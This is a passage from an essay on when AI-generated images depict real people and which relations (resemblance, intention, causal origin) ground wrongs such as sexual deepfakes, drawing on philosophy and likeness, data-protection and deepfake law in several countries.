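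Newall uses this to answer medical researchers who have tried to diagnose the woman in Rembrandt's *Bathsheba Reading King David's Letter*. Rembrandt's companion Hendrickje Stoffels is widely thought to have been the model, and various researchers have attributed the shape of the left breast to cancer, tuberculosis or an inflammation linked to breastfeeding. Newall thinks that if Stoffels did have cancer and Rembrandt copied the shape without knowing what it meant, the painting depicts the shape but not the tumour, whereas a photograph would have depicted the tumour.

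Unlike Hopkins's account, the rule explains accidental photographs without appealing to what the camera's designers intended. Newall points out that hardly anyone has read the patent for Daguerre's early photographic process. If Daguerre had wanted cameras to show only what their operators meant to show, we would still understand accidental photographs as we do now. The same objection applies to appeals to the intentions of an image generator's developers. On this account, what the model reliably does matters more than what the company hoped it would do.

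Newall's article sets digitally manipulated pictures aside as a complex case, so its rule has to be extended to generators. The extended rule handles most of the test cases well. A generator reliably conveys roughly what a person looks like when the name is famous, so someone who had never seen the politician could learn that from the image, but it doesn't when the name is obscure. The likeness to the woman in the café is due to luck, so it isn't reliable, and the borrowed pose conveys how the stranger stood but not who they were.

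The singer's case depends on how we describe the method. If the method is prompting this model for a famous pop star, and it nearly always produces a real star's face, the image is a good guide to what some real star looks like. But if the method is prompting a generator for a person, most of the faces will belong to nobody, and anyone who treats them as information about real people will usually be wrong. Newall's rule doesn't specify how finely to divide methods. This hardly mattered with painting and photography, because everyone already knew which was which.

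The rule has a similar problem with Beth's card. Newall allows a painting to have two subjects. Rembrandt presumably wanted viewers to see both Bathsheba and Stoffels, and Bathsheba is the *primary* subject because Rembrandt depicts her by depicting his model. The sender of the card wanted nobody to see Anna in it, so the card is more like the Libyan Sibyl. It depicts Beth alone if it counts as a handmade picture, but Anna if it counts as a photograph. Pierini, in *Deepfakes and depiction*, groups deepfakes with drawings and paintings, while Magnus finds that generated images depend on people's appearance in the mechanical way that photographs do.

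Masotti thinks that synthetic images pose a special problem for theories of depiction, and Newall's account suggests one explanation. For Newall, a standard of correctness is something like a convention, so a community could choose a different one. Besides the painters who put their pictures to a vote, Newall imagines a society whose photographers take pictures at random and file each one under whatever it looks like. When they want a picture of something, they take one from the right file and title it, and it becomes a picture of that thing, even if the camera was pointed at a cloud. A real society that did this would lose the value of photographs as records.

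People now use generated images in almost exactly this way. They make a batch, keep the one that looks right and put a name to it. They also lose much less, because the pictures were never records of an event. On Newall's reasoning, the presenter's purpose could well become the standard for interpreting a generated image. One obstacle is that many of these images look like photographs, which viewers interpret by a different standard.

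### Requiring two relations at once

Another kind of mixed view applies the same test to every picture, but the test combines several relations. If all three were required, only the politician would count as depicted, whereas if any one were enough, all five people would, including the neighbour whom nobody can see in the picture and the stranger who supplied only a pose.

A better proposal is that an image depicts someone if it is recognisable as them and either its maker meant to show them or their appearance is the source of the likeness. The politician and the singer pass this test, while the neighbour, the double and the stranger fail it. The test also sensibly implies that if somebody posts the café image under the double's name, the posted copy depicts her even though the original didn't. The image was already recognisable as her, and the person posting it means it to show her.

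This proposal is structured much like the theories that add a standard of correctness to what viewers can see, but it has some drawbacks. The blurred wedding photograph would no longer be of the bride's uncle, because nobody could recognise him in it. The birthday card would depict both twins, because it looks like both, the sender meant it to show Beth, and the face came from Anna. Some people may accept that, as Newall accepts two subjects in *Bathsheba*, but it is a surprising result for a card meant to show only Beth.

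The proposal also needs an explanation of why a person's thought and a pattern in a model's training data can both determine whom an image depicts. Newall answers the parallel question about paintings and photographs by saying that intention and causation are both ways for a picture to convey something reliably.

### More than one meaning of "of"

A pluralist about depiction holds that the phrase "a picture of her" names several relations, so no single test covers them all. The columns of the table can differ because they concern different relations. Similarly, if one city has more people and another covers more land, the question of which is bigger has no answer until someone specifies population or area.

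Writers on pictures have long drawn similar distinctions. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022), a paper about making pictures from verbal descriptions, cites Shatford's 1986 distinction between what an image is "Of" and what it is "About". Marchetti (2025), in *Triangulating Depiction*, describes an older version from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who separated the *image object*, what viewers see in the surface, from the *image subject*, what the picture is about. In Holbein's portrait, the image object is a man and the image subject is Henry VIII. These distinctions are more modest than pluralism because they still allow a single correct answer about the subject, while the pluralist thinks that even "which man is it?" can have several correct answers.

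Ordinary speech gives this some support. A detective who asks whether the security footage is of the older brother or the younger wants to know who was in the shop. A curator who labels an altarpiece a picture of Saint Catherine is reporting whom the painter meant to show, not who posed for it. A parent who says "that's a picture of my son's teacher" has recognised a face. It would be pedantic to say any of them had misused the word.

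Pluralism doesn't make every answer acceptable. Suppose thousands of people believe that a generated picture of a shoplifter shows a certain teacher, who says "that isn't me." Even if "of" is ambiguous, the two sides aren't merely talking past each other, because both want to know whether a camera caught the teacher stealing. For that question, the relevant sense of "of" is the one based on causal origin, so the teacher is right.

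Pluralism is less helpful when people disagree about the purpose. Suppose the singer finds out about the party invitation and complains that a stranger has used a picture of her. The host answers that it isn't a picture of her, because he had asked only for a famous pop star. A pluralist can agree with the singer about whom the guests will recognise and with the host about whom he meant, but this doesn't settle whether he has to reprint the invitations.

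## Which relation makes an image wrong

Even if the singer and the party host agreed about whom the invitation depicts, they could still disagree about whether he had wronged her. Her possible objections depend on different facts. If she says the guests will think she endorsed the party, her complaint depends on whether they recognise her. If she says the host was making fun of her, it depends on whom he had in mind. If she says a developer used her photographs without asking, it depends on where the face came from.

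Philosophers have mostly discussed such complaints in connection with sexual deepfakes. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, cites a 2019 survey in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, and 99% of those used women's faces.

### Deception and reputation

A generated picture of the teacher stealing from a shop can lose him his job only if somebody thinks it shows him. But viewers can make that connection without recognising the face. A user might post the face that the model invented for a neighbour, add her name and write that she is a convicted fraudster. Her friends would see at once that the picture isn't of her, but a landlord who has never met her might refuse her a flat. An image can therefore damage the reputation of someone it doesn't resemble, as long as something makes viewers connect it with that person.

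An image can cause damage without anybody having done wrong. The double's employer might see the café image online and conclude that she spent a sick day drinking coffee. The philosophical paper *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* asks which of the people involved in a deepfake fail to be honest, and here the answer seems to be nobody, since the user only asked for "a woman in a café". The double's complaint against the user begins when she writes to explain the problem. Taking the picture down would then be easy, and a user who refused would knowingly be leaving a false impression in place.

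An image can also harm someone without fooling anybody. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, retell a legend, probably untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson tells an aide to accuse an opponent of having sex with pigs. Johnson knows nobody will believe it, but he wants to make the man deny it. A fake video could force a denial in the same way. Rini and Cohen call this *illocutionary harm*, which people suffer when others illegitimately force them to say something they didn't want to. The video's claim may even be true. If someone in 2001 had faked a video of the actress Portia de Rossi announcing that she was a lesbian, she would have had to confirm or deny something she wasn't ready to discuss.

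The person shown can also be the audience. In an experiment Rini and Cohen describe, people who saw faked footage of themselves cheating at a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen worry that a steady supply of slightly altered videos could make people distrust their own memories. This would work only if those people recognised themselves in the videos.

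The philosophers Story and Jenkins also look at how an image affects a person's relations with others. According to *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick 2026), they think people have a right that nobody tamper with their social identity, because people have an interest in controlling their own social relations. Someone violates this right by distributing an intentionally *non-veridical* representation of a person, one that shows them as they are not. The argument depends on viewers connecting the image with the person, since otherwise the image couldn't change what anyone thinks of them. It therefore hardly applies to an image that stays on its maker's computer, and Story and Jenkins doubt that making one for purely private use is inherently wrong.

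### A private video and a private fantasy

Many people disagree with them about private use, as BOOM's *Why deepfake porn harms victims even though it's not really them* reports. The philosopher Carl Öhman tests this intuition with an example. A man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman from pictures she has put online, using technology that guarantees she can never find out and he can never show it to anyone. Öhman thinks most people would still say he is doing something wrong. Yet most people don't condemn an ordinary sexual fantasy about the same woman, and it is hard to say what the difference is. Someone who thinks only harm to others makes an act wrong can accept both the deepfake and the fantasy. The Prindle Institute's *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert’s Dilemma* discusses this position.

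Öhman argues that pornographic deepfakes and sexual fantasies look alike in isolation but differ in their social context, because the deepfakes belong to a system that reduces women to sexual objects and sexual fantasy in general does not. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains much of what is bad about real deepfakes, but thinks that a rich, straight, white man would also have a complaint about a secret video of himself. A more practical reply, on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), is that people can share a file and use it against the person it depicts. That is a good reason to worry about real files, which can leak, but it can't explain why the video in Öhman's example seems wrong, because he stipulates that nobody can share it.

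The example has all three relations. The video looks like the woman, the man chose her, and the software used her photographs. To find out which matter, we have to remove them one at a time.

Kirkpatrick also considers a version in which a lottery algorithm, rather than the man, picks the victim from collections of public photographs, and the man never learns who she is. Kirkpatrick still thinks that the man wrongs her. If so, a person can be wronged by someone who never had them in mind. But the lottery seems to remove the objection to having been singled out, which a woman could raise if her colleague decided to have such a video made of her.

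Rini and Cohen's idea of *virtual domination* helps explain that objection. On an early Reddit forum for deepfakes, users ordered videos by naming an actress and a sex act, as casually, Rini and Cohen write, as people order pizza toppings. Others wanted videos of ex-girlfriends or acquaintances. Rini and Cohen think this demand for specific women supports the feminist claim that, for some men, sexual domination is as much about power as gratification. The wrong they describe depends heavily on whom the user means to show.

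But intention can't be the whole explanation, because a fantasy is also about a specific woman. Kirkpatrick's answer is that a fantasy stays in the mind, while a deepfake is an object in the world. Image generators add another difference, because the user asks somebody else's system to make the picture. A man who tries to commission a nude painting of a colleague, unlike one who only imagines it, has treated her body as something he can order, even if the painter turns him down.

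The user's privacy is also a weaker argument against a developer's refusal than against police action. *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* (Sturino, 2023) draws on John Stuart Mill's principle that only preventing harm to others justifies force, and argues that possible bad effects aren't enough to justify restricting deepfakes by force. But a company that declines to make a picture isn't using force, and the user remains free to imagine anything. So someone could consistently believe that the law shouldn't restrict private deepfakes and that companies should refuse to make them.

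### Someone's photographs as raw material

Benn attributes the wrong to a lack of consent. People who agree to have sex haven't agreed to be recorded, so guests who find a hidden camera in a holiday flat have a complaint even though the sex was consensual. Making a sexual image of someone requires separate consent. Using software to add sexual content to an innocent photograph also makes a sexual image, so Benn thinks it requires consent too.

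The argument depends on when an image is "of us", and Benn gives two possibilities: we may be *identifiable* in it, or we may have a *material connection* to it, like the physical link between a photograph and the person in front of the camera. A woman can object if someone makes pornography with a photograph of her from the neck down, even if she couldn't recognise herself in it. Benn quotes Susan Sontag's remark that people would probably prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another splendid Holbein portrait.

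Identifiability is close to what the resemblance view requires, and material connection is a form of causal origin. Benn cites Putnam's ant in doubting that identifiability alone is enough. Benn also considers identical twins, one of whom appears in pornography while the other objects that people will think it is her. Her objection is understandable, but so is the reply that nobody photographed her. By the same reasoning, the double in the café would have at most a weak claim against the creation of the image, even if the user had asked for a naked woman. She would have a much stronger claim against anyone who posted it under her name.

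Benn says less about intention. In a note, Benn leaves open whether deliberately showing someone is enough if the maker used no photograph of them, but in the conclusion Benn says the argument can cover purely synthetic pornography intended to make a person identifiable. The latter view is more plausible. If a colleague with an excellent memory drew a woman naked without looking at any photograph, she would object for much the same reasons as if he had used software. Using her photographs may add to the wrong, but he can wrong her without them.

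The lack of consent explains why a sexual deepfake wrongs someone, but not why it is worse than a fake of the same person singing. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently think the sexual fake is worse. This doesn't seem to follow, since someone can regard boxing as a good job and still think that punching a stranger is much worse than knocking his hat off.

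Kirkpatrick gives the software a larger role. He argues that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, and that others can violate this interest without harming them, just as a trespasser who damages nothing still wrongs the landowner. In one example, a deepfake reproduces, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor performed and released. It shows nothing new about the actor, but Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs them. He compares it to a creditor forging a cheque for exactly the £50 he is owed. The amount is right, but only the debtor had the authority to sign. Kirkpatrick calls the wrong *algorithmic conscription*, meaning that software uses someone's face as material for a performance they never agreed to give. Labelling the video as fake doesn't remove the wrong, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

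The limits of such complaints are unclear. If the user in the borrowed-pose case had asked for a naked figure with a different face, Benn's argument would probably give the stranger only a weak claim, because Benn thinks that claims grow stronger as the image comes to resemble the person. If a single pixel of someone's photograph supplied the skin colour, Benn suspects that the link would be too weak to require consent. Training data is the hardest case. Benn notes that if the link between photograph and image is never lost, everybody whose pictures trained a model could object to any pornography it produces. Their complaint would be about how the developer built the model, and refusing one user's prompt would do almost nothing to address it.

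If the images in all five test cases were degrading, the people concerned could have quite different complaints.

| Complaint | What it requires | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| People will believe or repeat something damaging about me | Viewers connect the image with the person | The politician, the double and the singer, and the neighbour if someone adds her name |
| Someone made me the object of a degrading request | The user had the person in mind | The politician and the neighbour |
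| Someone used my photographs | The image derives from them | The politician, the singer and the stranger whose pose the user borrowed |

The neighbour and the stranger might each have a complaint, even though neither image depicts them on the more plausible versions of every view. A rule that protects only the people an image depicts would therefore leave out some of the people the image could wrong.

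### When the attempt fails

Suppose the user who types his neighbour's name asks for a picture of her naked, and the model invents a face as before.

The user is like a man who drills a hole in the wall of a changing room and finds a locker blocking the view. The locker doesn't excuse him, because he didn't know it was there, and we would blame him nearly as much as if he had succeeded. Still, a woman who was changing at the time has less to complain about than if he had seen her. The user's request is likewise wrong because of what he was trying to do. But the picture itself shows a naked woman who doesn't exist, and if another user had got it by typing an invented name, nobody would have been wronged.

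It is less clear whether the failed attempt wrongs the neighbour herself. On Kirkpatrick's account it apparently doesn't, since the software used nothing of hers except her name. If the wrong lies in treating a particular woman as something to order, the attempt does wrong her. If she found the prompt on his computer, she would be relieved that the model got her face wrong, but she would still want to keep away from him, and it would be natural for her to feel that he had done something to her.

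A developer can justify a refusal without settling which relation makes an image wrong. When the system reads the prompt, there is no picture yet, and it may be unclear whether the model can reproduce the named person's likeness. Even if the model invents a face for the neighbour, the user can add her name to it, which may convince people who have never met her, or upload her photograph to get a better likeness.

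A developer has a reason not to help even if they know the attempt will fail. A locksmith who learns that a customer wants to break into his ex-girlfriend's flat should refuse the job, even if she moved out last month. In *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, a briefing for a British bill, McGlynn (2024) argues that the law should cover asking for such images as well as making them. Part of the argument is that criminal law publicly condemns wrong conduct, and a request can deserve condemnation whether or not the picture turns out well.

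This argument depends on what the user wants to show the neighbour doing. If he asks for a picture of her as an astronaut for her birthday card, he has her in mind just as much, and he wrongs nobody. If the face doesn't look like hers, he is only disappointed.

An image can also be harmful without a wrongful attempt. Someone might ask for "a famous pop star sunbathing naked" and get a picture of the unnamed singer. The user didn't single her out, but the picture is recognisable as her and derives from her photographs, so it has both connections to her that Benn describes. A system that looked only for names would miss this. If the user recognises her and keeps the picture for that reason, he can no longer say he had nobody in mind.

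### Why most pictures of real people should be allowed

Requiring consent for every picture of a real person would go too far, because a head of government could then veto political cartoons. Kirkpatrick agrees. An animator who draws an embarrassing and untrue caricature of a politician doesn't wrong the person in the picture, and neither does a hobbyist who paints a celebrity from a photograph or a customer who shows a hairdresser a picture of a stranger. Kirkpatrick explains this by distinguishing *depiction*, in which an artist interprets a person, from *simulation*, in which software processes the person's facial data to produce something new.

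This distinction works badly for image generators. Suppose a satirist who can't draw asks for a crude cartoon of the prime minister as a leaking tap. The model relies on what it learned from photographs, so Kirkpatrick's account seems to imply that the cartoon wrongs the prime minister, while an identical one drawn by hand doesn't. The account also gives an easy defence to the colleague who drew a woman naked from memory, since he used no algorithm. What a picture shows and how people use it seem to matter more than the tool that made it.

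Benn's account is easier to reconcile with satire because it requires consent only for certain kinds of content and use, such as pornography and perhaps advertising. Benn still thinks politicians have a reason to object to fake speeches, apart from any effect on voters. But the public's interest in criticising politicians can outweigh that reason, especially when nobody could mistake the speech for a real one.

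Realistic political images of real people can also be useful. In 2023 the American commentator Jack Posobiec broadcast a fake video of President Biden calling Americans up to fight in Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait, then told viewers that it was made with AI and showed what could happen. Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, treats this as an example of how openly synthetic images can show other people what someone imagines the future will be like. This used to require artistic skill. The warning would have been much weaker if the video had shown an anonymous president.

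Someone can cut off the explanation and pass the clip around as news. Kirkpatrick discusses this problem in the case of deepfakes made for teaching and blames whoever distributes the edited version. That seems fair, but a developer who can foresee the editing still has a reason to put a label inside the picture, where it is harder to remove.

A blanket rule would also harm history and journalism. A teacher who wants to show Abraham Lincoln walking through a muddy street can't ask his permission, and no pupil is misled if the teacher explains where the picture came from. Rini and Cohen mention the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, which used a related technique to place volunteers' faces over those of victims of homophobic persecution. Viewers could see the victims' emotions without learning who they were. A system that refused to put one real person's face on another's body would have blocked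 this use.

Refusing an image just because it resembles somebody creates a different problem, since the user may not have asked for a real person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that nearly every generated face matches someone if the standard of likeness is loose enough, so a system using such a standard would refuse almost all of them. A stricter standard would cause fewer refusals, but some people would be refused repeatedly. A woman who looks like the singer might upload her own photograph to try out a haircut and find that the system won't edit it. Rewording the request wouldn't help, because her face triggers the refusal.

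Resemblance can't give people a general right to forbid images. If it did, Beth could stop her twin Anna from making pictures of herself.

The case for acting on resemblance alone is stronger when the content is damaging and the user has nobody in mind. Someone who needs a picture of a burglar for a crime-prevention leaflet loses nothing if the system detects that the face looks like a local teacher's and generates another. The system can do this without determining whom the first picture depicted or refusing the request. A cartoonist who wants the prime minister can't accept a different face, so a mistaken refusal leaves the cartoonist with no picture.

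## How likeness law decides whom an image shows

Laws rarely define when a picture shows a particular person. They forbid certain uses of a person's *likeness*, the legal word for recognisable appearance, and leave courts to decide whose likeness a picture contains. Most of these laws rely on recognition, as the resemblance view does, but some also depend on what the publisher knew or whose photographs went into the image. They also protect people against different harms, so a law against unpaid endorsements and a law against sexual fakes can treat the same picture differently even if it shows the same person under both.

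### Laws based on recognition

Section 3344 of California's Civil Code applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" to advertise or sell something without their consent. Under its test for photographs, a person is "readily identifiable" if someone looking at the photograph "with the naked eye can reasonably determine" that the person depicted is the one complaining. This test is written for photographs of an actual person, whom viewers only have to identify. A generated face fits better under "likeness", which the section doesn't define.

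A likeness doesn't need to include a clear face. In 1994 a beer advertisement used a drawing of an old-time baseball game. The artist had copied the pitcher from a newspaper photograph of Don Newcombe at the 1949 World Series and changed the number on his shirt. The pitcher's features were only partly visible, but Newcombe and people who knew him recognised him. In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find him readily identifiable, mainly because no other pitcher in the evidence stood the way he did. In California, a borrowed pose can therefore be enough if it is distinctive, but an ordinary pose, such as leaning on a wall, presumably isn't.

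German law protects private people more fully. Under section 22 of a 1907 statute, the *Kunsturhebergesetz*, nobody may distribute or publicly display a person's image without that person's consent, even for non-commercial purposes. This covers drawings as well as photographs. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice considered an advertisement that showed a football goalkeeper from behind. The court thought it was enough that people who knew him could recognise him from features such as his build and hair. German judges therefore accept recognition by acquaintances, which protects a neighbour or a teacher whom the general public has never seen. The exceptions in section 23, most importantly for images from contemporary history, protect much political reporting and satire.

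The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, is narrower. It criminalizes knowingly publishing certain intimate images without consent, including generated ones, which it calls "digital forgeries". The image must show an "identifiable individual", someone who appears "in whole or in part" and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" accompanies the image. A reasonable person viewing the image as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". If the person depicted is an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm.

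The realism requirement excludes some images that plainly target a real person. If a woman's colleagues circulate a crude cartoon of her naked, everyone in the office may recognise her, but nobody could mistake it for a photograph. A photorealistic image with "made with AI" printed across it is harder to classify. A prosecutor could argue that the body and face still look authentic, while the defence could argue that an image "viewed as a whole" includes its label.

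The word "appears" causes a different problem. If the café image were sexual, the double's face would seem to be on display, but the double could be said to appear in the picture only if a chance resemblance is enough, and the Act doesn't settle whether it is. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which the European Parliament approved in June 2026 (Kammer 2026, *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*), also concerns identifiable people, so it will probably raise similar questions.

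### Deep fakes of people who may not exist

The EU's AI Act has a much broader test, but it requires only a label for most images that meet it. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that "resembles existing persons", or existing things such as places and events, and that somebody could wrongly take to be genuine or true. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make such content has had to disclose that it is artificial, but people who make it for purely personal purposes have not.

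An introductory passage of the Act calls for "appreciable" resemblance, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) interpret as a high level of similarity, though not an exact match. The system's user must compare the image with its subject objectively and consider how far the image reproduces the subject's distinctive features. One example is a generated video of "an individual resembling a politician" giving a speech.

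Under the guidelines, a simulated person counts as resembling an "existing" person if they resemble someone who "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". A realistic picture of an old fisherman can therefore be a deep fake even if he looks like no fisherman who ever lived. A picture of a human flying without equipment falls outside the definition, provided it can't mislead anyone. According to *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*, a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, plausibly existing subjects were added to the earlier draft.

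The Commission's reading stretches the word "existing" to cover people who merely could exist. Its reason is that pictures of invented people can also deceive and manipulate viewers, which is true. For example, a company could mislead buyers by inventing a satisfied customer who doesn't resemble any real person. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could decide that "existing" has its ordinary meaning.

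Whether the maker intended to deceive is irrelevant for much the same reason. The duty protects viewers, and an image can mislead them even if its maker meant no harm. Under the guidelines, makers should consider the context and the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and older people if they are likely to see the image, rather than an imaginary average viewer. If the work is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional, the maker must still disclose the deep fake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

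If a business published all five of the test images as realistic photographs, they could all be deep fakes under this definition, and nobody would have to decide whether the singer's picture was of the singer. Such a broad definition works for labeling because adding a label takes little effort. A developer who used it to decide which images to refuse would have to refuse almost every realistic picture of a human being. Labeling an image also doesn't make it lawful. The Commission points out that data protection law and national rights over a person's image or voice still apply when a deep fake shows an identifiable living person.

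### Lookalikes and robots

In 1983 Christian Dior wanted Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis in an advertisement showing a wedding party. She didn't endorse products, so the advertisement's makers hired Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked remarkably like her. New York law forbids the use of a living person's "name, portrait or picture" in advertising without written consent. Dior argued that the picture was of Reynolds, who had agreed to it.

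In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Dior had advertised with a photograph of Barbara Reynolds, a Jacqueline Onassis lookalike. On the causal view, Dior was right that the photograph showed Reynolds. But the judge held that a "portrait or picture" could include a "close and purposeful resemblance to reality", and ordered Dior to stop using the advertisement. Reynolds could still enjoy her resemblance at parties or use it on stage, but she couldn't appear in an advertisement that passed her off as Onassis.

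The word "purposeful" matters because the judge could rely on intention as well as resemblance. Dior chose Reynolds because she looked like Onassis. Someone who appears in a café's advertisement by accident would get much less help from the judgment.

*Allen v. National Video* (1985) concerned another lookalike from the same agency. A chain of video shops advertised its membership card with a picture of Phil Boroff, who looked like Woody Allen, standing at a counter with tapes of Allen's films. The judge was reluctant to hold that this was Allen's "portrait or picture" as a matter of law, since some viewers might see only a man who resembled him. She instead found for Allen under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, because consumers were likely to think he had endorsed the shops.

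A court that only has to decide whether customers will draw a false conclusion about endorsement doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute about whose face an image shows. Under this test, a clear disclaimer can also affect the outcome. The test is little use to a private person, though, because customers don't care whether someone they've never heard of endorses a video shop.

In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement for Samsung video recorders used a robot rather than a human lookalike. The robot wore a blonde wig, an evening gown and jewellery, and stood beside a board recognisable from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, sued. The federal appeals court held that a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under section 3344. But California also has a judge-made right of publicity, which protects a person's *identity* more generally,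 and the court allowed White to pursue that claim. It said the details, taken together, "leave little doubt about the celebrity the ad is meant to depict". A jury later awarded her about $403,000.

Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full appeals court to reconsider the case, objected that advertisers could now be liable for merely reminding the public of a celebrity. That seems a fair worry, because most things that remind people of Vanna White aren't pictures of her. If a generator's developer applied *White* strictly, a request for "a robot game-show hostess" might need Vanna White's permission, even though the user didn't ask for her face and the image doesn't show it.

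In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), the actress Lindsay Lohan complained that a character in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* was based on her. New York's highest court accepted that a computer-generated figure could be a "portrait" under New York law, but it saw only a generic "twenty something" woman with no particular identifying features. The judgment suggests that a generated image of a generic woman on a beach is probably not a portrait of a real person, and that a user can borrow a celebrity's general style without making a portrait of her.

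German courts allow more room for art. A singer who looked like Tina Turner appeared on the poster for a tribute show, and Turner sued. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice held that a picture of a lookalike can be an image of the celebrity if it gives the deceptive impression that it shows the celebrity herself. But it allowed the poster because artistic freedom protected the show's advertising and the poster did not falsely claim that Turner supported the show or took part in it.

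LeBron James's lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, combines several of these claims. According to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), the basketball player is suing in federal court in Manhattan. The defendants are PlayVision, the company behind a sports-betting research app called Bron, and its two founders. The complaint describes an advertisement in which an AI-generated figure sat in a locker room and scrolled through the app. The figure had James's tattoos and voice and wore his number 23 jersey, with "Bron" on it. Reposts helped the advertisement reach about a million views before it was removed.

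CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reports that James accuses the makers of violating his publicity rights and his trademarks. The court has not ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, the case probably won't do much to clarify when a generated face depicts someone. The nickname, the number and the tattoos all identify James, and the trademark claim can succeed, as Allen's did, without a ruling on whom the image depicts.

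A closer precedent for the accidental double is the English case *O'Shea v MGN* (2001). A newspaper carried an advertisement for a pornographic website, with a photograph of a model who happened to look just like Ms O'Shea. She sued for defamation, arguing that people who knew her would think she had posed for it. The judge accepted that English defamation law, as it stood, might support her claim, because it didn't depend on the publisher's intention. He rejected the claim anyway, because publishers could not check every photograph against everybody who might resemble the model, and liability would restrict freedom of expression too much.

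That reasoning applies well to a user who generates one picture of a woman in a café. It may apply less well to a large AI company, which could compare faces automatically. But the company would need a photograph of her double to find a match, and collecting photographs of everyone in the country to prevent accidental likenesses would be much more intrusive than most of those likenesses.

### Laws based on where the image came from

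Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice held that information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A recognisable face could meet this test by its content. A picture of an invented face might also meet it if a landlord receives it labelled with a real woman's name and uses it to decide whether to rent her a flat.

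The regulation applies to what a company does with the data at each stage, so it can protect people who don't appear in the final picture. If a user uploads a photograph of an identifiable stranger, the company receives personal data and needs a legal basis for processing it. A user who uploads one for purely personal reasons is exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover the company. *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), the Danish government's draft law on digital imitations, explains that an imitation of someone's appearance may itself be personal data if the person can in practice be identified from it, alone or combined with other information.

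It is harder to say whether a trained model contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract people's data from it or obtain the data with ordinary prompts. The singer has a good argument that the model contains her data, because a general prompt produced a recognisable picture of her. The argument is much weaker for someone with three photographs among billions in the training data.

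Two Chinese cases distinguish more clearly than any of these rules between whether a person is recognisable in an image and whether the image was made from footage of them. In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on claims by two women who modelled in short videos in traditional Chinese costume. A company had taken their videos and replaced their faces, but kept the costumes, make-up, lighting and camera movements. It offered the results as templates in a face-swapping app for paying users to insert their own faces.

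China's Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image by which a particular person can be identified. The court held that the company had not infringed the women's portrait rights, because it had removed their faces, the most recognisable part of the videos, and the remaining footage was not tied to either woman in particular. But the company had infringed their rights in their personal information by collecting videos that contained their faces and processing them with AI without consent. The court awarded them compensation.

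These rulings fit the case of the borrowed pose almost exactly. The stranger can object to how their photograph was used, even though the finished image isn't of them. An American court would find it harder to reach the same result under likeness law alone, since Newcombe's claim survived because people could still recognise him.

The draft describes a partly overlapping offence that already exists in Denmark. Section 264 e of the Danish Criminal Code applies to people who, without justification, share material in which they have used someone's name, picture or other information to manipulate that person's appearance improperly. For sexual material, making it is enough. A user who puts a colleague's face on a naked body therefore commits the offence even without showing the image to anyone, which answers the question raised by Öhman's secret video for Danish law. It is less clear whether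 the offence covers a sexual image generated from a neighbour's name, because the user supplied her name but the software never had her appearance to manipulate.

American law on child sexual abuse material covers images "created, adapted, or modified" so that an "identifiable minor" appears in them. The person must be "recognizable as an actual person" by their face or another distinguishing feature. They must also either have been a minor when the image was made or be someone "whose image as a minor was used" to make it. Proof that an earlier image was used is therefore needed only if the person was already an adult when the new one was made.

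Prosecutors don't have to establish who the child is, because the statute's definition does not require "proof of the actual identity of the identifiable minor". Publicity law doesn't need this rule because the person who claims to be shown brings the case. In these prosecutions, the victim may be unknown, and an offender shouldn't benefit from investigators' failure to find them. A separate part of the law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from such material showing a real minor, so a company doesn't need to match a face to a known child before it blocks the image.

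### What the publisher knew and what the user wanted

California's section 3344 requires knowing use, so a café owner who puts the generated woman on a menu, unaware that she has a double, doesn't knowingly use anybody's likeness. The judge-made right of publicity has no such requirement, and California courts have not treated mistake as a defence to it. The double would still have to show that the owner used her identity, which is difficult if the owner had never heard of her and the model was never given her photograph.

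Laws that focus on a user's request are closer to the intention view. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. McGlynn had argued for this kind of law. The request is an offence whether or not anyone makes the image, so a man who asks a stranger online for fake naked pictures of his neighbour can be guilty even if the stranger never replies.

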